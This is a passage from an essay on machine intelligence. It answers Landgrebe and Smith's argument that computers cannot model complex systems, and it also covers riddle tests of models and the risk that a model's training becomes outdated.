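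Whether he was right about that is largely an empirical question. The altered riddles led many models to misjudge what was relevant, but Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided the mistake, so running on fixed parameters doesn't make it unavoidable.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the human mind and body as a complex system that keeps changing, exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and doesn't settle into predictable patterns. In their view, no mathematical model can describe such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour. They conclude that computers, which can only run mathematical models, can't have general intelligence and won't master human language.

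The argument conflates predicting a system with matching its abilities. Nobody can predict the weather in a particular town a year from now, but a simulation can produce a realistic year of weather. Similarly, to prove a theorem, a machine wouldn't have to predict what a particular mathematician will write next. It also wouldn't have to work like a brain, any more than an aircraft has to flap its wings. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language looks doubtful now that chatbots hold long conversations on almost any subject, though the two could answer that this still falls short of mastery.

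Their point about change is more persuasive. A model learns from text written before its training ended, and later changes in the world may make its standards misleading. A model used by a doctor might have learned to rely on a test that misses new strains of a virus. If someone gives it a report of the test's failures, it can take them into account, at least in that conversation. But it also needs a way to detect similar failures that nobody reports to it.
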